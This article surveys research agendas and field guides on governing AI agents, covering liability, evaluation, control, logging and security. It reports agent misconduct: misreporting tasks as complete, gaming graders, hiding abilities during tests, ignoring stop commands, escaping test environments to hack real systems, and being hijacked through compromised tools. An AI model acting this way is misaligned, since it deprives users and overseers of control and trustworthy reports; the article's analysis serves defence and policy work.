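# Field guides and research agendas on the governance of AI agents

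## What AI agents are and why groups map the open questions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the world, with limited human direction. Agent governance covers the rules, institutions and technical measures that aim to make the use of agents safe and accountable. Computer scientists have tried to build software agents for decades, but agents that can handle a wide range of everyday tasks became publicly available only recently, and the rules for them are still limited. Since 2023, think tanks, advocacy groups and academics have published several documents that list open questions about governing agents and classify the available measures. Some are field guides, which survey the area for newcomers. Others are research agendas, which set out questions for others to work on.

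### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot asked to plan a holiday returns text, and the traveller still has to do the booking. An AI agent can make the bookings itself. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of the academic literature, makes the same distinction. It says that generative AI can plan a trip, while an agentic system can also book it and check that it does not clash with the traveller's other commitments. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Kolt (2025), describes agents as actors and chatbots as tools. In its longer travel example, an agent compares destinations against a budget, books flights and rooms, arranges a visa and looks after the traveller's home during the trip.

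An agent usually runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but the software around the model is different. Developers call this software scaffolding, and as Kolt describes it, it supplies planning, memory and tool use. It prompts the model to break a request such as "a week in Lisbon" into smaller tasks, keeps a record outside the model of the dates and prices found so far, and lets the model call other software, such as a search engine, an airline's website or a payment service. The result of each call goes back to the model, which produces the next step. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, used an ordinary web browser, typing, clicking and scrolling much as a person would.

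This changes the consequences of a mistake. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, the traveller may well catch the error before booking, but an agent that makes the same error has already bought the ticket. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents with access to files and email, whose small conceptual errors can turn into irreversible actions.

The line between a chatbot and an agent is less clear than the Lisbon example suggests. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reports that people in the field use "agent" for everything from a system that answers one prompt to a customer-support system that works through many steps. A common approach is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) takes this view from earlier work by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, in which an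 image classifier that only predicts has little agency and a language model that plans and uses tools has much more. This is a sensible description, but it is awkward for legislators, who have to decide which systems a rule covers. Raji and Bashir warn that a poor definition can misdirect policy.

### What agents can do now

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is perhaps the most telling single measure of unaided agent work. It uses real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth about $600 each on average. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. In one project, the task is to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring, replacing the emerald-cut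 stone with a marquise-cut one, and to produce photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from one of the two organisations that developed the index, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In November 2026, thirteen months after the launch, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a new record of 41.3%.

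Part of the rise comes from better scaffolding, the software around the model. In the update that includes Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The index therefore tracks the model and its scaffolding together, which is probably right for governance because people use them together.

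The scores also depended on how the work was checked. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge gave OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. For one architecture job, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the accompanying 3D model was malformed. Someone had to open the 3D file to catch this, and a client who only glanced at the picture might have paid for the work.

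The index is of little help in judging how an agent would handle a trip to Lisbon, though. Its projects only require the agent to deliver a file. The agent signs no contracts and spends none of the client's money, so one that tends to overspend could still get a high score. An agent that matches a freelancer on many single jobs also may not be a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

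### Who answers for a bad booking

Suppose an agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong week. A model developer trained the language model, and an agent builder wrote the scaffolding and connected it to a payment service. A deployer, such as a travel company, offered the agent to its customers and set the spending limit. The user typed the request. The error can also affect third parties who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a friend whose passport details went to the wrong airline. A different party can hold each of these roles, or one company can hold several. OpenAI, for example, was the model developer, agent builder and deployer for Operator.

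Everyone in this chain has a decent excuse, and all the excuses can be true at once. The developer made a general-purpose model and had no say in what the builder connected to it. The builder included a confirmation step, but the deployer switched it off because customers found it annoying. The deployer points to the request, which said only "early June". The user never saw the purchase before it went through. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses this general problem as "many hands": when many people design, build and run a system, the most visible cause of a harm is often far from the decision that mattered.

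Agents make the difficulty worse because software takes the last steps before the harm and may misreport them. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing and trying to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own machines. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. The study raises the question of whether the person who made the request, the agent framework's developer or the model's provider is at fault for such failures, and leaves the answer to lawyers and policymakers.

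Existing law settles some of this, at least for purchases in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* examines the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted. The act covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include any automated means of starting a transaction without a person's review. An AI agent can therefore probably bind its user to a purchase, even if the seller's side is automated too. But a user who had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error may be able to cancel, even if the error was the user's own, and the provider cannot remove this right in its terms of service. The Future of Privacy Forum gives this as a reason why many shopping agents still ask for confirmation before they pay. Much of the Lisbon case therefore depends on the confirmation step that the deployer switched off.

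The harder cases are those in which an agent does something nobody quite asked for. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that an agent can overstep its authority by filling gaps in its instructions, and gives the example of a user who ends up paying to keep a hundred self-heating mugs of matcha going at once. If the agent were a human travel agent, courts would turn to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Scholars disagree about whether that law fits software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the American rules from 2006, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt surveys both sides and suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. Kolt also cites an objection from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. A principal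 is not liable when an agent exceeds both its actual and its apparent authority. A human agent would then have to answer for the harm, but if the agent is software, there may be nobody to hold liable.

Even a perfect liability rule, which sets out who must pay for or put right a harm, would need evidence. A data breach researcher writing in Fortune (2026) explains why that evidence may be missing when an agent makes a purchase. The retailer may recognise which company provides the agent but not the particular agent, and the payment service keeps its own records under its own labels. Unless the records match, no one can follow the purchase from instruction to charge. Two proposals address this gap directly. An agent identifier is a label that lets others tell that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one or whose. An activity log records what the agent did so that others can review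 it later.

### Guides, agendas and their readers

The wrong flight has raised questions of contract law, payment systems, software design and model training. Few people know all four fields, which is one reason to map the open questions. Another is that there is little settled research to consult. Raji and Bashir started from more than 3,000 search results and narrowed them to 995 works on AI governance. They then removed 552 on physical devices such as drones and 389 on other kinds of AI. They dropped 33 of the remaining 54 for lack of peer review, which left 21. Sixteen of those date from 2025, and the reviewers label only one of the 21 as empirical in their table. The peer-review filter also excludes what think tanks usually publish, so someone who relied on academic reviews alone could miss much of the mapping.

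A field guide helps people get oriented quickly, such as an official responding to a consultation or a researcher from another discipline. It explains how agents work, describes the problems they pose, and sorts the possible interventions, meaning any technical, legal or institutional measures to reduce harm from agents. A research agenda identifies useful projects for researchers and gives funders a reason to pay for them. Many documents do some of both.

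These documents also differ in how much they commit to. The easiest approach is to list questions, such as how an airline can tell that its customer is an agent, who pays for a wrong booking, and what happens when ten thousand agents try to buy the same cheap seat. A list gives readers nothing they need to disagree with, and more questions can always be added.

An author can sort interventions by the kind of harm they prevent, by who has to carry them out, or by whether they work before or after something goes wrong. The choice affects what readers notice. For example, listing an agent identifier under security presents it as a way to trace attackers, while listing it under consumer protection presents it as a way for a traveller to get a refund.

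Authors open themselves to criticism when they rank questions, since putting one first means putting another lower. Ranking also requires a standard, such as urgency or neglect. An urgent question needs an answer soon, while a neglected one gets little work relative to its importance. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys the attacker, could be extremely urgent and still have plenty of security researchers working on it. A funder deciding where the next grant would make the most difference cares about neglect, while an official whose department is about to deploy an agent has more reason to care about urgency.

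### From 2023 to 2026

Two documents from 2023 preceded the current guides and agendas. Chan and colleagues published "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. General-purpose agents hardly worked at the time. AutoGPT, an early attempt released in March 2023, could in principle order a takeaway or build a website, but Kolt describes its performance as not especially reliable. The paper was therefore largely anticipatory, and Kolt still cited it two years later when defining an agent. In December 2023, OpenAI, which develops agents itself, published a white paper on governing agentic systems. OpenAI proposed practices for the companies and people involved and included open questions about the parts of its advice it did not yet know how to carry out.

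The first proper map of the open questions came the next year, in October 2024, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a report on preparing for AI agents. Kolt's article came out in January 2025, the same month as Operator. In April, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed describing agents along four dimensions and applied the scheme to systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. Also in 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a field guide, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report on interacting agents. All of these works predate the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent at the time of its release could complete one project in forty. Their lists of problems may have held up better than their expectations of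 how much time there was to solve them.

Governments took up agent governance in 2026. On 22 January, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents and called it the first of its kind (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Shapira and colleagues note that in February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on agent standards that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. In a review published in July, Raji and Bashir wrote that they knew of no formal governance framework specific to agents other than Singapore's.

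## CSET's 2024 workshop report on preparing for AI agents

CSET held its workshop on AI agents in May 2024, eight months before OpenAI released Operator. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), published that October, summarises the discussion and sorts the possible responses into three groups: better evaluation, technical guardrails and legal guardrails.

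### The workshop

The report has eighteen authors, five of whom organised the workshop for CSET. The others include four law professors, two cybersecurity researchers, the head of policy at METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and an office director at DARPA (the US military's research agency). Only one author, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, worked for a company that builds leading models. Alan Chan, whose 2023 paper on agentic systems the group drew on, joined the discussion but did not help write the report.

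Toner and colleagues say little about how the sessions ran. Legal scholars led the session on law, and the group tested an agent by asking it to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington. The agent got both the book and the branch wrong. In earlier trials, it had made one fully correct reservation and another in which only the branch was wrong.

That is the only experiment in the report, and it is really an anecdote. A workshop like this can show that informed people from different fields recognise the same problems, and sometimes where they disagree, but not how often agents fail or whether a proposed guardrail works. Its conclusions also depend on whom the organisers invited. The report blends most opinions together, so a phrase such as "several workshop participants" shows that a view had some support, but not how much or from whom.

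### Degrees of agency

Like Chan and colleagues, the report treats agency as a matter of degree, and it describes four traits that increase it. A more agentic system pursues complex or long-term goals, copes with open-ended and unpredictable settings, makes and revises its own plans, and acts directly instead of advising a person.

In hacking, for example, a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human scores low on direct action, because the human decides what to do with the advice. A system that can win a staged hacking contest by itself is more agentic. One that can plan and carry out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction scores high on all four traits.

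A system can also be high on one trait and low on another. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played without human help, but in a small and orderly environment. Chess programs of that era also had a database of openings and endgames, which reduced the need to adapt during play.

The scheme has no weights or threshold, so legislators would still have to set their own cutoff. It is more useful for finding something to regulate. According to the report, a personal assistant restricted to a few approved booking services works in a simpler environment than one with free access to the web. A deployer could therefore make the same assistant less agentic, and probably safer, by removing its browser. But an agent confined to online actions can still affect the physical world. For example, a bot that manages a shop's stock can order goods or hire people through a website.

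In mid-2024, agents were too unreliable for any of this to be urgent. Errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step task only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 95% of the time. Because a fairly small improvement in each step can make a useless product useful, there is good reason to prepare while agents are still unreliable.

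### Opportunities and risks

Toner and colleagues only briefly mention the benefits of agents, such as more productive businesses, help for individual users and larger-scale scientific experiments. They expect commercial incentives to deliver whatever is useful, so they concentrate on problems that the market might not fix. They warn that this emphasis does not reflect how participants weighed the benefits against the risks.

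Most of the seven risks they list are existing problems that get worse when a system can act:

- **Accidents:** Developers cannot fully explain or guarantee the behaviour of today's models, and every outside system an agent connects to adds another place for something to fail.
- **Misuse:** Agents could let less skilled people carry out cyberattacks and let scammers work at a larger scale.
- **Responsibility:** It may feel natural to blame the agent when it pursues a user's goal in a way the user could not have anticipated.
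- **Privacy:** A personal assistant is more useful if it remembers a lot about its user. If the company can read that history, then police with a warrant, hackers and perhaps paying customers can get it too.
- **Dependency:** People may lose skills they no longer practise and come to rely on one trusted assistant. The company behind it could then manipulate them in private conversations, where outsiders are less likely to notice than on a public website.
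- **Collusion:** Simple pricing algorithms can already fix prices illegally. Agents that communicate with each other could coordinate in more ways, and people might find it hard to see.
- **Work:** A glut of cheap digital labour could displace or eliminate large numbers of jobs.

The report doesn't estimate the likelihood or severity of any of these risks, so it treats a price-fixing agent and mass unemployment in much the same way. It calls the list illustrative, and the list is best read that way.

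### Evaluating agents and their effects

Developers often test a language model by giving it prompts and grading its answers. Experts already disagreed about how much such tests show. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that safety is not a property of a model, and Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the workshop report, had replied that it sometimes is. Toner and colleagues consider testing the model alone insufficient for agents, because much depends on how an agent interacts with other systems. Without realistic test environments, people will discover an agent's risks mainly from what it does in the real world.

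The group also wanted data on agents' effects across society. The report compares this to monitoring pollution in the environment as well as at the factory. Governments or researchers could track layoffs in vulnerable sectors, survey people and businesses about their use of agents, and measure agents' share of web traffic. AI developers could publish anonymised usage figures and disclose how far they use agents in their own research. Some of these measures depend on other guardrails; measuring agents' share of web traffic, for example, requires a way to tell agents from people.

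A third idea was to use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, as targets. Developers like to top public leaderboards, so a benchmark for desirable behaviour could encourage it. But developers might tune their models to the test at the expense of everything else.

### Technical guardrails

A technical guardrail can apply to the language model, to the system built around it, or to the wider ecosystem of websites and payment services the agent deals with. The group spent little time on the model, partly because changing it seemed to make bad behaviour rarer but not to rule out particular actions. The ecosystem is more interesting because the companies that sell agents do not control most of it. For example, a payment service could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an identifier, whatever its developer prefers.

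Toner and colleagues group the measures by goal. For visibility, they suggest agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A basic identifier would only disclose that the user is dealing with an AI system, while a more ambitious one would be unique to each agent and link to information about its creator and purpose. It is unclear what would count as one agent, since that probably depends on how a company sells its product. Who gets to read the logs, and when, is a harder question.

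Controlling an agent requires a way to stop it and, where possible, undo what it has done. An agent that halts halfway through a task may cause harm, so it may first need to return to an earlier state or switch to a safe mode. Agents could also be required to show credentials proving that a particular person authorised a particular action. The report leaves open whether users, developers or regulators should exercise this control.

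To make agents trustworthy, meaning that they act as the user intends, the report recommends human review, understandable explanations, and testing agents together with the tools they will use. Human review only works if the reviewer gets clear information in time and has the power to intervene. The security and privacy measures include encryption, storing less data, and testing how agents respond to hostile input. An agent should also check with its user before following instructions from an outside source, which would help defend against prompt injection as well.

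These aims conflict because an activity log that helps an investigator also stores private information, and storing less data leaves less to investigate. The report gives the example of platforms that compare users' photos with a database of known child abuse images. The platform can match digital fingerprints so that no one has to look at the pictures, but it still needs access to unencrypted copies. Human review can also make agents less useful, since an agent that needs approval for every step saves its user little work. The report explains these trade-offs clearly but does not say how to resolve them.

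### Legal guardrails

Suppose a grocer asks an agent to cut the shop's electricity bill and gives it control of the refrigerators. The agent lets them warm up overnight, and a customer who buys fish the next day becomes seriously ill. Nobody intended this, and the grocer did not know about it.

Existing law applies to AI agents in principle, but it is less clear whose state of mind would count. Crimes often require a guilty mind, and neither the grocer nor the developer seems to have had one. Civil claims can depend heavily on what someone knew or should have foreseen, but courts have not settled whether software can know or foresee anything in the legal sense. If they decide that it cannot, the people involved could also be protected. An employer is often liable for an employee's wrongdoing, but on some readings of the law, an agent without a mental state commits no wrong for which the grocer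 or the developer could be liable.

Courts could avoid this by attributing a mental state to the agent, as they already do with corporations. Several participants stressed that treating an agent as a legal person for some purposes would not mean treating it as equivalent to a human. Lawmakers could design a limited legal status to serve a particular social or economic goal.

Negligence is probably the customer's best claim, because it can focus on the humans' own conduct, namely whether the grocer or the company that sold the agent failed to take reasonable care. A grocer who set no minimum temperature might well have been careless, and so might a seller that never tested the agent with refrigeration controls. Normal industry practice would influence a jury, so even voluntary promises, such as those AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, could gain some legal force. Courts could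 instead apply the standard they use for doctors, which the profession itself sets, but Toner and colleagues suggest that companies might face more liability under the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

The customer could also bring other claims. Product liability applies if the agent was defective when the company sold it. US courts have generally not held software companies liable under it, though that may be changing. Strict liability, which does not require carelessness, mainly covers abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives, so it is unlikely to cover managing a grocer's refrigerators.

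The authors openly disagree about agency law. Anat Lior, one of the law professors, has argued that the relationship between an employer and an employee is a good model for AI systems and their users. Noam Kolt, a fellow author, has expressed reservations. One difficulty is that the standard American definition of agency requires the agent to consent to act for someone else. Another is deciding whom the agent acts for. The grocer is the obvious answer, but less so when the agent does something very different from what the grocer wanted. One participant suggested recognising several principals, such as the user, the app developer and the model developer. But if their wishes conflict, it may be hard to say which of them should answer for the harm.

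Even a customer with a good claim needs money to sue, and any compensation comes after the illness. If the agent had instead cancelled an order and left a fishmonger with unsold stock, the loss would have been purely economic, which tort law (the law of civil wrongs) handles much less well. According to the report, liability doesn't have to slow innovation. When credit card providers became liable for fraud, they developed better security and fraud fell. Insurance could also help by spreading the cost and giving developers a reason to reduce risk.

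### Priorities

The report does not rank its questions, so a funder would learn what work is available but not where to start. It says that developing and prioritising a full set of governance objectives was beyond the workshop's scope, and invites others to do it. The closest it comes to a list of priorities is one suggestion for each group of guardrails: better measurement of agents, more thought about how technical guardrails can serve several objectives, and analysis of where legal doctrine needs updating.

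### CSET's later work on agents

CSET later devoted a workshop to one item from the 2024 list, AI companies' use of agents in their own research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on that workshop, a closed meeting held in July 2025. Agents had improved a lot since the library test. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models. The 2024 group had expected software engineering to adopt agents early because developers can quickly check whether code works. By July 2025, coding was indeed one of the areas where AI companies were getting the most value.

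Some participants expected automated research to lead quickly to systems far more capable than people, while others expected progress to slow and level off. More data may not settle the disagreement. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one side can treat that as evidence of limited general intelligence, while the other can blame the software tools and expect a quick fix. Most participants still agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

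This time CSET set some priorities among possible signs of progress. Participants ranked them, and the report lists fourteen, marking those that seem especially valuable or easy to collect. Three are marked as both: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research is advancing, and what researchers at AI companies say about their own work. Most of the evidence still comes from what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues discuss disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers but make no firm recommendations. They worry that a strict legal duty to disclose could lead companies' lawyers to restrict the information that staff now share informally with government.

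CSET notes that in 2026 Toner commented in The Washington Post on incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of test environments and tried to hack real systems. The 2024 report had called for more realistic test environments to reveal problems before agents were used in the real world, but none of its technical measures specifically addresses keeping an agent inside the test environment.

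Toner also joined an August panel on these failures, co-hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The topics listed in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* include the limits of current incident reporting and liability for crimes committed by AI agents. The 2024 report had suggested activity logs to help investigate incidents, but it did not propose requiring companies to report such incidents. It had also raised the problem of criminal intent. A company whose agent hacks someone during a test may not have the guilty mind that a criminal conviction often requires.

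## The IAPS field guide to agent governance

Six months after the CSET report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* (Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz, 2025), an introduction to the same subject for newcomers. It covers what agents could do in spring 2025, what might go wrong, and how to prevent it. It sorts interventions into five categories by the outcome each would bring about: alignment, control, visibility, security and robustness, and societal integration. CSET's workshop had left it to others to develop a full set of objectives, and these five categories are a reasonable attempt.

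In defining an agent, the guide stresses that people give it little or no explicit instruction about how to achieve its goals. For example, an office manager might tell an agent to keep the printers stocked without saying which supplier to use, how much to spend or whether a three-year contract is acceptable. The agent has to decide these things itself, and many of the problems in the guide arise from these decisions.

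The guide is a survey and reports no experiments of its own. It includes scenarios of life with millions of agents. These help officials who have never seen an agent at work, but how vivid a scenario is doesn't indicate how likely it is.

### The evidence in early 2025

According to the guide, agents struggled with complex tasks that take people hours or days, but were improving quickly. METR had published some of the best-known evidence for both points a month earlier.

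METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the experts' time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's later update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), lists the original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model that spring, as 56 minutes, with a confidence interval from 28 to 94 minutes.

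A 50% success rate is too low for jobs like paying invoices. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would need many more tasks, all of them very short. The average also doesn't show a deployer which tasks an agent can do reliably. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Testing an agent repeatedly on the exact job it will do is therefore more informative than looking up its time horizon.

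The 2025 research found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which proved too slow as a forecast. Starting from 56 minutes in March 2025, that rate implies about two and a half hours by the end of the year. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of five hours and twenty minutes, with a confidence interval that began at nearly three hours. On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

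The guide was right that long tasks are harder for agents, but the tasks that count as long are now much larger. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 20 very large software projects, and in June 2026 the best agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the test environment or the grading program instead of doing the work as intended. This matters more for governance than the success rate, because a client who checks only whether the tests pass may accept work that the agent never did.

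### Four groups of risk

The guide divides the risks into malicious use, accidents and loss of control, security risks, and systemic risks. A business that lets an agent buy its supplies could face all four.

In malicious use, the person running the agent wants to do harm. The agent supplies labour and skill that they would otherwise have to find elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lone operator who used two AI models to break into several Mexican government bodies. It also describes how a romance scammer's agent could talk to hundreds of victims at once, each of whom would see only one invented person. A business might get a convincing invoice from a supplier that does not exist.

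An agent can cause harm that nobody intended, because people leave out instructions that another person wouldn't need but an agent might. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, a purchasing agent told to cut costs could cancel fire extinguisher inspections.

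Loss of control begins when people can no longer stop or correct the agent, and it can be mundane. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an agent began bulk-deleting emails from the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she got to her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At the other extreme, Chocron and colleagues cite the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guide's second group covers both cases, although a stop button that works from a phone would have solved the first and probably not the second.

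Security risks arise when an attacker takes over an honest organisation's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gives its purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker cannot approve payments but the agent can, so the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and pays out money, and the records look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy".

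This example differs from malicious use because the agent belongs to the victim, and this affects the remedy. A model provider probably does some good by closing a scammer's account. Closing the victim company's account would also stop the payments, but the company may need the agent to pay its real suppliers.

Systemic risks come from the use of many agents across society and can arise even if no agent malfunctions. If thousands of businesses replace their purchasing staff with agents, each decision may be sensible, but the staff still lose their jobs. If a few companies supply most of the agents, they could also gain a lot of power over everyone else. These risks are the hardest to connect to a specific measure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper on technical systems for managing agents, leaves out effects such as widespread unemployment to keep its scope manageable.

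### Alignment

Alignment measures try to make an agent act in line with the values, intentions or interests of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. One of the guide's examples is an agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a purchasing agent can buy paper now and save £100 for certain, or wait for a sale that has a 50% chance of saving £250. Waiting saves £125 on average, so an agent that maximises expected savings will wait. A small business that is short of cash might much prefer the certain £100. The agent would then have taken a risk that its principal would have refused, even though it calculated the expected savings correctly.

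Training the agent to share its principal's attitude would fix this case, but not one in which someone else bears the risk, because an agent perfectly aligned with a reckless owner would be reckless too. The guide also lists multi-agent training, in which agents learn by interacting with other agents, and tests of how well aligned an agent is.

It is hard to know whether alignment has worked. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or given false information. A good test result could mean that the agent is well aligned, or only that it recognised the test. Deployers therefore need measures that still work if alignment has failed.

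### Control

Control measures keep an agent within set limits whatever it is trying to do. The guide's examples include ways to interrupt or shut down an agent, limits on the tools it can use, and rollback, which undoes the agent's actions.

Interrupting an agent can be difficult. Besides the case of the deleted emails, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that an Australian telecoms company's software agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. A stop command has to reach the program doing the work before its next action. Even then, staff have to call back the technicians already on the road.

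Rollback is meant to repair this kind of damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, distinguishes three forms of rollback. If a purchasing agent has recorded the wrong price for paper, the business can correct the agent's memory. If the agent is halfway through an order, the business can cancel the steps already taken. But if the agent has already paid, someone has to get the money back, which may depend on a bank or a reluctant supplier. The survey considers this last form the most important, because changing the agent cannot reverse its effects on the outside world. It is also the rarest form, and two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

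Sometimes nobody can undo the action. In another case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an agent trying out the functions of a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When someone asked it to reverse this, it could not give the stranger their place back.

A sensible response is to identify in advance which actions are hard to reverse and require approval for them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools that agents use on a five-level scale of reversibility. The rating depends on both the tool and what the agent asks it to do, and the system specifies what the agent must save beforehand to make recovery possible. On recorded agent runs, the scheme held back the harmful action in all 29 relevant attacks, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing caught 18. The scheme added only nine extra approval requests in 1,209 harmless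 runs.

This result is promising, but it covers only 29 attacks, and the ratings are open to dispute. Only 75 of the 148 ratings approved by an AI-assisted reviewer matched the scheme's own. Waghmare and Sufi also found in experiments with files, databases and web browsers that recovery depends on what has changed since. For example, last week's price list is easy to restore unless a colleague has added to it in the meantime.

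### Visibility

Visibility measures let people observe and understand what agents do and what they are capable of. The guide includes agent identifiers and activity logs in this category. Like a car's number plate, an identifier does not have to show everyone the owner's name, as long as an authorised person can look it up.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their own agents as having separate identities. The others let agents share access keys or use an employee's login. If three agents and an accountant use the same login, the payment record cannot show which of them paid a fake invoice.

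The attack on Hugging Face shows how this causes problems between companies. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began reconstructing what had happened, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its evaluations. Neither company knew what the other had found until the two investigations connected, because the traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to tell that the agent was OpenAI's.

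Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. An investigator puts a distinctive code, such as a made-up returns number, in a message the agent will read. The agent passes the message to its language model, so the code ends up in the records of the company that hosts the model. The investigator tells that company the code and roughly when the agent read it, and the company searches for the matching account. A criminal could remove odd-looking codes before they reach the model, so the researchers also tested signals built into content the agent needs, such as a particular combination of subject and tone. The method cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model on private computers, and it works only if the host has kept its records.

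Many have not kept their logs for long, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes to storage costs and privacy policies. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that investigators may also struggle to find anything in the logs, because they contain long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetition. An agent can even destroy logs. In one of the directorate's examples, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The directorate recommends giving agents no power to change their logs.

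Visibility mainly makes other measures possible and prevents little by itself. A perfect log of the 200 deleted emails would not have brought them back. The answers to the guide's open questions about identifiers, such as who should issue them and what they should reveal, depend a good deal on which measures the identifiers are meant to support.

### Security and robustness

Measures in this category protect agents from outside threats and keep them reliable under bad conditions. The guide's examples include limits on access, tests in which people deliberately attack the agent, and sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything important.

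The company with the purchasing agent could have used all three. It could have limited the agent to approved suppliers and small payments, checked its permissions at every payment instead of once at installation, and hired someone to try to trick it. It could also have kept the agent apart from other systems, so that someone who broke into one small tool could not reach the bank account.

An agent often picks a tool by reading its description, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can therefore publish a harmful tool with a persuasive description to make agents more likely to choose it. The directorate recommends standard descriptions without persuasive language.

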